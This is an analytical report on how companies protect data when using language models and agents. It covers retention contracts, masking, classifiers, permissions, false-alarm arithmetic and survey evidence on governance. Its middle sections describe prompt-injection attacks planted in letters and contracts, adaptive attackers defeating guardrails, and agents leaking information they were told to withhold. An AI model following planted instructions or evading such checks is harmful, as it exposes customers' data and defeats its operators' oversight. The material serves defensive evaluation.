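A buyer can check some of these controls directly. For others, it can only confirm that the provider has recorded the right setting.

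| Control | What the buyer can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Contract wording, and whether anyone in the company has opted in | Whether the provider trained on the text anyway |
| Zero retention | The retention setting in OpenAI's or Anthropic's console, or "ContentLogging: false" on Azure | Features outside the promise, and copies held by outside tools |
| Chosen country | The region and the type of deployment | Where the provider actually processed a request |
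| Customer-held keys | Whether old text becomes unreadable after a test withdrawal of the key | Access while the model is working |
| Own machines | Outgoing network traffic | Leaks between colleagues |
| File permissions | What a junior test account can get the assistant to reveal | Files that nobody thought to ask about |

The checks on file permissions and the company's own machines provide the strongest evidence, because the buyer sees what the system does. A console setting is weaker evidence, but checking it would catch a common mistake, such as leaving a new project out of the zero-retention agreement. Anthropic, for instance, applies zero retention to each customer organisation separately and does not extend it automatically to new ones.

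### From absorbed secrets to misused access

In 2023, companies feared that a provider would train its models on their secrets and reveal them to others. These controls have largely addressed this fear for companies with business contracts. The provider promises not to train on their text, and under zero retention it stores much less data. A company that trusts no provider can run a model itself. The fear is still justified for employees who use personal accounts, which these contracts do not cover.

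Promises to limit data retention cover less when a customer uses agents. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and its zero-retention terms exclude the connector that links Claude to outside tools. If a customer hosts the agents itself, Anthropic doesn't keep the transcripts, but the customer has to protect them.

Agents also raise a fear that has little to do with the provider. The insurer's agent could e-mail a customer list to the wrong address even if the provider kept every promise in the contract and neither trained on the list nor stored it. The insurer has to prevent this itself, because it decides what the agent may open and send.

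## How guardrail tools work and what they miss

Guardrails let the insurer check what its staff and agents send, which no contract with a provider lets it do. Most products combine several tools that fail in different ways.

### A message's path through the guardrails

Suppose a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into the insurer's assistant and asks for a draft reply. The guardrail tool first runs a pattern search, which takes less than a millisecond and looks for text with a fixed format, such as a card number or an access key. If SafeGPT, the guardrail system that Desai and colleagues built, finds a live key, it blocks the message and prompts the employee to remove the key. A pattern search cannot find secrets that have no fixed format, such as the name of a company the insurer plans to buy.

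Next, a classifier, usually a small model that sorts text into categories, scores the message. It might give the letter a score of 0.83 out of 1 for containing a planted instruction, and the guardrail acts on any score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. SafeGPT blocks high-risk text and asks the employee to confirm medium-risk text.

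Masking then replaces personal details with placeholders, as Salesforce's Agentforce does. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same numbered placeholder and a second person a different one, so the model can tell the two people apart. Masking can still spoil a task. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal sends requests to language models, and points out that a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date. The gateway can instead insert a realistic false value, which keeps the text readable, but a false date of birth could still produce the wrong age.

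The model writes an answer from the masked text, and an output check runs similar searches and classifiers on that answer. The check can catch another customer's policy number that the assistant found in the company's files. It may have to hold back text until it has scanned the text, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes, so the user waits longer.

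Another guardrail limits what an AI agent can do. Software outside the model checks each action against a list of permissions. For example, an insurer might let its agent read claims but not change account numbers, and require a person to approve any payment above $500.

### Judging text and enforcing permissions

Unlike pattern searches, classifiers and masking, permissions don't depend on judging what a text contains. If an agent has no permission to change account numbers, any attempt to change one fails, whether the agent misread a letter, followed a hidden instruction or obeyed a careless employee. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also distinguishes tools that classify incoming text from tools that limit what a compromised model can do.

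Permissions give a firmer guarantee than a text filter because the check is much simpler. A filter must recognise a secret or a hostile instruction in any wording, and the insurer can't test it on every possible letter. A permission check only has to compare the requested action with a short list. With ten actions and three staff roles, an engineer can test all 30 combinations in an afternoon.

PayPal's gateway both detects sensitive text and enforces access rules. Sasidharan and colleagues call the detection probabilistic, and say it reduces exposure without guaranteeing that no sensitive value gets out. The access rules either allow or refuse a request. The gateway applies them before it obtains the credential for the provider's model, so a refused request never gets that credential. If either check fails to work, the gateway refuses the request, so a fault in the guardrail can stop people's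 work.

Permissions only protect a system if someone sets them correctly. The Binance thieves used a deployment token that worked as intended. Permissions also do little to control content. An agent that is allowed to e-mail customers can send one customer's diagnosis to another, and the permission check will pass because both addresses are on the list. The insurer still needs a text filter for messages the agent is allowed to send.

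### Why most alerts can be wrong

Three numbers describe how well a text filter works:

- The detection rate is the share of messages containing secrets that the filter flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right.

Suppose a company's staff send 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them hold secrets. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% produces

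0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts and 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false ones.

Its precision is 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, so fewer than 9% of its alerts are right. Five secrets still get through. In general,

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of all messages that hold secrets.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
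|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 1,000 messages hold secrets | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| A third of messages hold secrets | 31,667 | 667 | 97.9% |

Perfect detection hardly improves precision, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it to nearly half. The last row matters because many tests resemble it. For instance, *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, used a test set in which a third of the prompts were malicious. A filter whose alarms were right 98% of the time in such a test would have alarms that were right less than 9% of the time at the company in the example.

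Detectors for hijacked agents can be good at ranking attacks above harmless runs and still give mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that ranks a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

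A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four guardrails on harmless prompts, although those guardrails are built to detect harmful requests, not company secrets. The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites the security vendor Cyberhaven, which classed 34.8% of the data that workers submit to AI tools as sensitive. By that definition, nearly every alert would be correct, but the company would get more than 30,000 a day and have to work out which mattered.

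### Staff time and switched-off filters

If a reviewer needs three minutes per alert, the 1,094 alerts in the example take about 55 hours a day to review, which requires seven full-time staff. They spend 50 of those hours on false alarms. The company could avoid this work by letting the filter block messages automatically, but the filter would then stop 999 harmless messages a day, and some of the senders would turn to a personal chatbot.

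Checking fewer messages can raise precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a similar example, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where the base rate is higher. Suppose 80 of the 100 secrets come from departments that send only 10,000 of the messages. Filtering just those departments gives 76 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 43%, but leaves the 20 secrets from the rest of the company unchecked.

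More often, staff who receive too many false alarms tell the filter to ignore whatever set it off. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions to the rules 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack, so maintainers do not seem to have revisited the riskiest ones first.

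These rules detect intruders rather than pasted secrets, and a company may manage its own filters more carefully than volunteers manage a shared collection. But the incentives are similar, because people have a reason to add an exclusion when a false alarm occurs, and removing it later is nobody's job. A filter that caught 95% of secrets when the company bought it may catch fewer two years later, even if the software has not changed.

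### The SafeGPT experiment

Desai and colleagues tested SafeGPT against simpler tools on three sets of synthetic prompts. Judging by their percentages, the sets held about 100, 75 and 50 prompts. The smallest set is the most relevant because it imitates work in healthcare, finance and companies with trade secrets. SafeGPT combines pattern search and name recognition with a knowledge graph, a map of internal projects and terms drawn from company documents. The graph should help it recognise secrets that have no fixed format.

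| Tool | Sensitive prompts missed (of 22) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 7 | 22 |
| Pattern search only | 7 | 14 |
| Keyword list | 0 | 14 |
| Name recognition only | 16 | 0 |

SafeGPT missed as many sensitive prompts as the pattern search and flagged eight more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues explain that the knowledge graph reacts to internal terms even in harmless sentences, and describe the result as a deliberate preference for blocking too much. That would be reasonable if SafeGPT had caught more sensitive prompts. A plain keyword list caught every sensitive prompt with fewer false alarms, perhaps because the synthetic prompts used obvious words.

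On the set of 100 prompts about personal data, SafeGPT caught 42 of 60 sensitive prompts and the pattern search caught 40. Neither raised any false alarms. Removing SafeGPT's simplest component, pattern search, cut its detection rate from 70% to 15%, while removing name recognition or the knowledge graph changed nothing. On the third set, which contained policy violations such as abusive text, SafeGPT caught all 45. The other tools caught none, but they search for secrets and had little chance of recognising abuse.

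The paper's summary gives a precision of 92%, a detection rate of 87% and a false alarm rate below 12%. Its detailed results do not support these figures for leaks, where the detection rate was 70% on one set and 68% on the other. The samples were also small, so these rates are uncertain. The 68% rate comes from catching 15 of 22 sensitive prompts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 84%. Desai and colleagues did not test how SafeGPT performs over months of use or against people trying to get around it.

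### Masking tools on easy and hard text

Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup compared four ways of masking personal details in 100 synthetic CVs. Pattern matching plus a rule for the applicant's own name caught 88.9% of the details. It missed only referees' names, which have no fixed format and were not given to the software in advance. Adding name recognition raised the result to 100%. The fastest design added 13 milliseconds to a model call of about nine seconds. The researchers also had to stop the software from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

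One of the designs that scored 100% used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on harder material, 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, which included health details, religion, criminal records and dates of birth. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%.

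The test material explains much of the difference. The CVs were all in English, followed one layout and used only five referees' names, and the researchers had written extra patterns for exactly the addresses and dates in the CVs. The insurer's letters will be harder than the CVs and probably easier than the 25-language set. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio found every e-mail address without a false alarm, but only 52% to 62% of locations. A single figure for "personal data" can therefore hide the fact that a tool is poor at finding diagnoses, even if it is excellent at finding e-mail addresses.

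### Comparisons of commercial and open guardrails

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. By March 2025, Unit 42 had sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, with every filter on its strictest setting.

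| Platform | Malicious prompts caught at input | Harmless prompts flagged at input | Precision if 100 of 100,000 messages are malicious (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 0.7% |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but also flagged 125 more harmless ones, 95 of them mathematics questions. All three platforms flagged at least one harmless request to review code, which matters to a company whose programmers are the heaviest users. The output filters caught almost nothing, partly because the model often refused the malicious requests that reached it. The malicious prompts asked for harmful content, so the results do not show how well the platforms would stop a customer list from leaking. The results are also more than a year and a half old, and the products may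 have changed since then.

Default settings can make a guardrail useless. In Wavestone's comparison, two open-source tools, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, flagged every prompt as malicious and a third, LLM Guard, flagged none. A company that installed LLM Guard without adjusting it would see no alerts and might conclude that it had no problem.

Guardrails have even more trouble with long documents. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven open guardrails on 683 commercial and 510 public contracts, planting instructions in some of them. The two worst flagged more than 90% of the clean commercial contracts and all the public ones. Another flagged no clean contracts but caught almost none of the planted instructions. The guardrail that best distinguished altered contracts from clean ones still flagged 15% of the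 clean commercial contracts. When the researchers raised its threshold to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught 38% of the planted instructions in the commercial set.

A contract is difficult partly because the guardrails read it in pieces and flag the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. If a filter has a 1% false alarm rate per piece and a contract has 30 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

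1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%,

assuming the pieces are independent. A rate measured on short chat messages therefore says little about documents. Contracts are also full of legitimate commands, since telling people what they must do is their purpose.

General language models did much better at the same job. Heimann and colleagues had a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each contract and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, check what the first flagged. On the commercial contracts, this pair caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. The researchers work for Ivo, which sells AI contract review and benefits if buyers distrust ready-made guardrails. They also wrote the planted instructions themselves, from a few templates. These points can't explain the whole gap, but a language model acting as a guard reads the same untrusted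 text as the model it protects, so it may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

A newer version of a guardrail can be worse than the one it replaces. One guardrail's first version flagged 0.6% of clean commercial contracts, and its second flagged 61%. A company that updates its filter automatically could suddenly find most of its contracts blocked.

### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

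The preprint Vassilev (2025) argues that if prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many forbidden ones. For any large number n, only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts need a program longer than n bits to print them. If a checker could prove that one particular prompt needs such a long program, another program could search through all prompts and proofs, find that prompt and print it. This search program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, far fewer than n, which contradicts the proof. The checker therefore cannot prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev gives a second version for models with a limit on prompt length.

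Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any guardrails. This step is less rigorous than the others, because the statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of a computer program, and a filter can block a prompt without using that length. A filter that blocked every message would stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that let useful messages pass. Vassilev also counts approval workflows and limits on actions as guardrails, but if the insurer never connects its agent to the payment system, no prompt can make the agent pay.

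Even if the result holds, it does not estimate everyday risk. It would apply equally to a filter that missed one attack in a billion and to one that missed half, and it does not measure how long an attacker would have to search. NIST notes that the proof does not show how to carry out an attack and that systems can still be made hard to exploit. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new weaknesses, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The proof also does not cover an employee who pastes a password by mistake, because it concerns deliberate attempts to defeat the guardrails.

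### Careless staff, faulty agents and determined attackers

Guardrails are most useful against careless staff. If an employee pastes an access key while fixing a bug, a pattern search will usually find it because the key is not disguised. The tests provide much weaker evidence that filters can catch project names, diagnoses and other secrets with no fixed format. For these, warning the sender may work better than alerting a reviewer, because the sender usually knows whether the text is confidential. Handling the 1,094 alerts in the example would then take many employees a few seconds each, instead of occupying seven reviewers. Neither filters nor warnings help with text that staff type into their own phones.

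When an agent makes a mistake, it has often sent information to the wrong person. A salary figure can go to the payroll manager but not to a colleague, and a filter that reads only the text cannot tell the two messages apart. *CI-Work* (2026) tested models on simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on some information and withhold the rest. The models broke the rules on what to share at rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a company does not have to rely on that. An agent that cannot open the salary file cannot send it to anyone, so the insurer should restrict agents' access first and use text filters for the remaining risks.

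Against determined attackers, scores on fixed tests overstate the protection, because attackers adapt and the test prompts do not. One sign of this comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, where the guardrail with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of public test prompts but only 33.8% of new ones. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

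1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a company that watches its alerts can lock an account after the first few. A filter is therefore more useful when somebody responds to its alerts, but that is hard to sustain when 11 of every 12 are false. Requiring a person to approve payments above $500 limits the loss when an attack gets through, but an attacker could still take $100,000 by getting the agent to send 200 payments of $500 overnight. The insurer therefore also needs a daily limit.

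## Whether guardrails change the decision to deploy

A guardrail can lower the risk of using a language model, and it can change a company's decision about deploying one. It can also do either without the other. Let D₁ be the probability that a project goes live within a year if it has a guardrail, and D₀ the probability if it doesn't. Then

decision effect = D₁ − D₀.

If the insurer's assistant has a 70% chance of going live with a guardrail and a 50% chance without one, the decision effect is 20 percentage points. Measuring this effect is hard because the insurer decides only once, and nobody sees what it would have done otherwise. Researchers have to compare it with other companies or projects that are alike in everything else that affects deployment.

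A fair test compares the harm with and without the guardrail for the same amount of use. Otherwise, a guardrail that makes each user safer can look harmful because it also brings in more users. Similarly, an approved chatbot can increase a company's total leaks because many employees use it.

### Four combinations

A guardrail may change the decision to deploy by lowering the risk. For example, a reviewer might reject an insurer's AI agent because it could pay a fraudulent claim, then approve it once engineers remove its permission to send payments. Of the 35 agent developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine controlled which data and tools their agents could use, and 14 added checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly. The interviews don't establish how often these measures led to approval.

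Guardrails can also reduce risk without changing the decision to deploy, as when a team that would have deployed anyway makes its agent read-only to keep it from corrupting records. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams that run agents care more about the quality of the agents' work than about security, and get much of their security from the system's design, for instance by making agents read-only. In the accompanying survey, 69% of respondents said their agents retrieve confidential data.

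A guardrail can reassure a company into deploying an assistant without reducing the risk. LLM Guard, one of the tools in Wavestone's comparison, flagged no malicious prompts on its default settings. If a security chief approves an assistant because LLM Guard is installed, but it is still on those settings, the company deploys something it would otherwise have held back, and each letter the assistant reads is as dangerous as before.

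Finally, a control may change neither. A company that has already decided to deploy might add a written policy that its staff never read. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and staff compliance, while 23% enforced their rules at the moment of use. Some employees do follow written policies, so only part of that 31% is an example of a control that changes neither.

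### Databricks' finding

The largest reported effect comes from *State of AI Agents*, a January 2026 report by Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building AI applications. The report draws on anonymised records from more than 20,000 customers, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Companies that actively used AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production. Governance here includes guardrails, but also rules on how applications may use data and limits on how many requests they may send. Databricks calls governance the precondition for deploying agents at scale.

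Usage records are more reliable than surveys in one way, because nobody has to remember or guess. But Databricks does not define a project, so a chatbot for one team and a bank's fraud detection system may each count as one. It also does not say how much a company must use governance tools to count as an active user, or which companies it compared active users with.

SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) compares companies that have governance tools with "the average firm". If that average includes the companies with the tools, they can make up at most one in 12 customers, or 8.3%, or their projects alone would exceed the total. If they made up 5%, they would average about 28 times as many projects per company as those without the tools. The headline figure could therefore be consistent with very different gaps between companies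 with and without the tools.

The customers also range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, and the report mentions no adjustment for size. A bank with 50,000 employees can run more AI projects than a 20-person start-up and is more likely to have a security department that buys governance tools.

### How selection could explain it

Companies may buy governance tools because they already have many projects. Take 1,000 invented customers. Of these, 100 have a lot of AI in production, with an average of 24 projects each, and the other 900 average two. Every company buys the governance tool when it reaches its tenth project, and the tool has no effect on anything. The buyers still have

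24 / 2 = 12 times as many projects as the rest.

The tool could also produce the same ratio with only a modest effect. If the buyers would have averaged 20 projects without it, the tool raised their average by 20%, which is useful but far less than a twelvefold increase.

Databricks' own product director, Craig Wiley, described this order of events to SiliconANGLE, saying that companies start to worry about governance "once organizations have built enough that it starts to get nerve-wracking". His account suggests that governance is not a precondition for a company's first projects. It might still be one for later projects, if nervous managers would otherwise have stopped adding them.

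Use of AI Gateway, Databricks' governance product, rose sevenfold between January and October 2025. If that means seven times as many customers, at least six in seven of the October customers weren't using it in January. Many of their projects could have gone live before they started using the tool, and Databricks doesn't explain whether it counted those projects.

Databricks also found that companies using its evaluation tools, which test how well an AI system performs, put nearly six times more projects into production. Large ratios may therefore be typical of any product that companies need once they have AI in production. An easy check would be to calculate the ratio for a product that cannot influence deployment, such as a billing dashboard. If dashboard users also had 12 times as many projects, the governance figure would mostly reflect which companies buy extra products.

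A better check would follow each company over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers told to use AI, avoids comparing adopters' output with non-adopters', because the two groups differed beforehand. It compares each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracts the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. For governance tools, suppose buyers went from 20 projects to 24 in the six months after the purchase, while similar companies without the tool went from 20 to 23. The estimated effect would be

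(24 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 1 project.

Databricks presumably has the records for this calculation. The result would still be misleading if companies tend to buy the tool when they are already preparing many launches, because the purchase would not have caused those launches. The published twelvefold figure is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

### Governance and readiness

*The State of AI Security and Governance* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) calls governance the strongest predictor of whether a company is ready for AI. Google commissioned and paid for the study and helped write the questionnaire. Analysts at the alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, interpreted the answers. Google sells both AI and security services, so it benefits if companies believe that better security leads to more use of AI.

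In a summer 2025 survey of 300 IT and security professionals, 46% of organisations with comprehensive policies were early adopters of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that about a quarter of organisations had comprehensive governance, which is roughly 75 respondents. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error around the 46% would be about 11 points, but the gap between 46% and 12% is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

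The link between having a policy and deploying agents could still run in either direction. A company that starts using agents soon needs rules for them, and a company without agents can put off finishing its policy. These effects would produce the pattern in the survey even if no policy had ever led to a deployment. In addition, the survey covered policies, which may not involve any guardrail software.

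Readiness is also a weak measure of safety. Help Net Security reports that organisations with established governance are more confident that they can protect their AI, but the survey did not measure whether they had fewer leaks. If confidence rose while the number of leaks stayed the same, the policies would have reassured organisations without reducing leaks. Among all respondents, 73% were neutral or not confident about their organisation's ability to carry out an AI security strategy.

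Other vendors have found that governance delays or blocks AI projects. In *Control*, a report by Box, which sells file storage and management, 76% of respondents said their current governance requirements slowed the deployment of agents, although 93% thought better governance would speed it up over time. For *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, the automation company Zapier surveyed 200 technical staff and leaders at firms with at least 1,000 employees, and 93% said governance constraints at least occasionally kept AI projects out of production. "At least occasionally" is a low threshold, like those in the survey questions about delayed projects.

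Databricks says governance gets projects into production, while Zapier says it is the biggest barrier to wider AI use. Both can be right, because "governance" can mean a monthly committee meeting that delays a project or a filter that could save weeks by letting the committee skip low-risk cases. Both companies also conclude that customers need more built-in governance of the kind their own products offer.

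### More testing, less permission

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July 2026 to 59% in August. Among companies with AI agents, the share that let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56% over the same month. If tools that check AI gave managers the confidence to deploy it, use of the tools and permission for AI to act alone should tend to rise together.

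VentureBeat had asked similar questions in June.

| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Allow or plan unreviewed changes | Saw a tested system fail customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | about two-thirds | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The permission figures for July and August leave out companies without agents, and the August failure figure covers only companies that test before release. The earlier figures may cover slightly different groups. The June numbers come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the July failure rate comes from a summary by Renascence.

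The surveys are weak evidence for a change of this size. Respondents were self-selected readers and panel members, and VentureBeat recruited a separate group each time. Even with random samples, the margin of error around the 19-point fall would be at least 12 points either way. Permission had also risen between June and July, and companies are unlikely to have loosened their rules one month and tightened them the next. Permission fell even more among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August sample (53%, up from 44%) does not explain the overall fall.

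Evaluation tools, which test a system before release or on samples of its work, are also not guardrails in the strict sense, because a guardrail works while the system runs. Some companies may have switched to OpenAI's tools from a competitor's, which would raise OpenAI's share without any increase in testing. Because the surveys used separate samples, they cannot show whether the companies that adopted the tools were the ones that withdrew permission.

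Still, the results are a reason to doubt that buying a tool leads directly to trusting it. A useful test may reduce deployment. If the insurer's evaluation shows that its agent misreads one medical report in 50, the sensible response is to keep a person in charge of payments. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies tested systems before release had seen at least one system pass and then fail customers within the past year, so they had grounds for keeping human review. Among companies with agents, the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

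Full trust in automated evaluation rose from 5% of respondents in June to 13% in the July survey, while the share reporting failures stayed near half. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes the rise mainly to companies that had not yet had a failure reach their customers. These companies may have better tests, or they may have been lucky so far. Very few respondents reported full trust in either month, about eight in June and 14 in July.

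VentureBeat also found that companies whose tested systems had failed were the most likely to be removing people from the process. Selection could also explain this, since a company with 50 agents has more chances of a failure than a company with two, and more reason to automate its approvals.

### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attempts to make language models break their instructions. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he accuses vendors of selling protection against a problem their products do not solve.

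The argument begins with an account of a guardrail sale that Schulhoff admits is somewhat speculative. A worried security chief asks a vendor for help. The vendor runs automated attacks on the company's models and gets them to produce hate speech or bad advice. The alarmed security chief then buys the vendor's guardrail, which supposedly catches almost every attack.

According to Schulhoff, the automated attacks would have succeeded against any company, because no current language model resists every malicious prompt. If so, a successful attack reveals nothing about whether this particular company is in danger. In terms of odds,

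odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(success if dangerous) / P(success if harmless).

If the attack succeeds every time in both cases, the fraction is 1 / 1 and the odds do not change. The attack gives the security chief no new information, and the alarm comes from seeing it happen. A test could be informative if it measured how long the attack took or what it achieved. An attack that extracts another customer's diagnosis is much more serious than one that produces an insult.

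Schulhoff argues that guardrails also fail. Vendors usually test them on fixed lists of old attacks written to defeat other systems. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested guardrails and other defences against attackers who adjusted their prompts as they went, and every defence was easy to break. In live competitions, guardrails slowed attackers a little but did not make them give up. Schulhoff concludes that guardrails offer no protection and probably make companies overconfident.

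If this is right, the guardrail may affect deployment less than the sale suggests, because the vendor's demonstration created much of the worry that the product then removed. A company that was ready to deploy before the demonstration, and deploys after buying the guardrail, has paid for the guardrail without changing its decision. The guardrail changes the decision only if the company was already holding back before the demonstration.

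Schulhoff also thinks most companies have little to fear from such attacks. A chatbot with no access to company data can only say things that the attacker could get from a public model. An assistant that searches files is safe if its permissions are set correctly. The risk is serious for agents that read outsiders' text and can also act, such as an assistant that reads and sends e-mail. Schulhoff recommends isolating these agents and restricting their permissions. The essay originally criticised CaMeL, a system that limits an agent to the permissions its current task needs, but in February 2026 Schulhoff added a note that the attack described in the essay does not work against CaMeL. This correction strengthens the case for restricting permissions rather than filtering text.

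Schulhoff sells courses and attack-testing services, which compete with guardrails for the same budgets. The technical part of the argument does not depend on this commercial interest, because the detection rates in independent tests and the NIST proof are also evidence against relying on text filters to stop determined attackers.

### What filters do besides stopping attacks

Schulhoff's essay covers deliberate attacks but not employees carelessly pasting sensitive data into a model, where filters are most useful. A filter bought to catch these mistakes can make a company safer, even if a skilled attacker could defeat it in minutes.

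Guardrails also produce logs, which can reduce the size of a loss if someone reads them in time. Suppose a faulty agent sends 20 customer records a day to a wrong address. The company loses 20 records if someone reads the log every evening, but 600 if nobody looks for a month. Schulhoff agrees that monitoring, compliance and governance are valuable. But Cybersecurity Insiders found that 91% of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted.

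The insurer may also buy a filter to satisfy an auditor or regulator. If either requires evidence that the insurer checks outgoing text, a filter can get the project approved even if it rarely catches anything. The filter may also reduce the insurer's legal risk, because a court may be more lenient with a company that took precautions. A filter that only satisfies the auditor gives customers mostly reassurance, because their risk doesn't fall unless the filter works.

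### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned guardrails to some companies or projects and then tracked their decisions to deploy. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it tested a different control, a rule that staff must disclose when they used ChatGPT. The study was small, and 92 managers at a large consulting firm completed it.

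The managers rated research briefs by two junior analysts. Each brief had two versions, one that the analysts wrote on their own and one that they revised with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned managers to two rooms, and the survey disclosed which version involved ChatGPT in only one room. All managers then rated the risk of misinformation and confidentiality breaches, and indicated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to let analysts use ChatGPT for each part of a brief.

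Disclosure did not change how risky the managers thought ChatGPT was. The average was 4.58 out of 5 without disclosure and 4.56 with it. But it changed how much that worry mattered. Without disclosure, a manager who rated the risk one point higher was 0.51 points less willing to allow ChatGPT. With disclosure, the difference was

−0.514 + 0.549 = 0.035 points,

which is practically zero. Disclosure thus seems to have broken the link between worry and refusal without reducing the worry itself. It also did nothing to stop an analyst from pasting a client's secrets into ChatGPT, though a manager who knows about the use can check the work more carefully.

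Overall willingness hardly changed, with an estimated effect of 0.10 points, plus or minus about 0.3. The figures imply that managers who gave the highest risk rating became about a third of a point more willing, while those who rated the risk at 4 became about a fifth of a point less willing. A control can therefore shift decisions in companies where the most worried person has a veto, even if it leaves the average unchanged.

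This result is fragile. The change in the link between worry and refusal was barely statistically significant, and most managers rated the risk near the top of the scale, so their ratings varied little. Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with managers one standard deviation more worried than average, but that would be a rating of 5.26 on a scale that ends at 5. The managers also only said what they would allow. The briefs they used were made with ChatGPT 3.5, a far weaker model than their companies use now.

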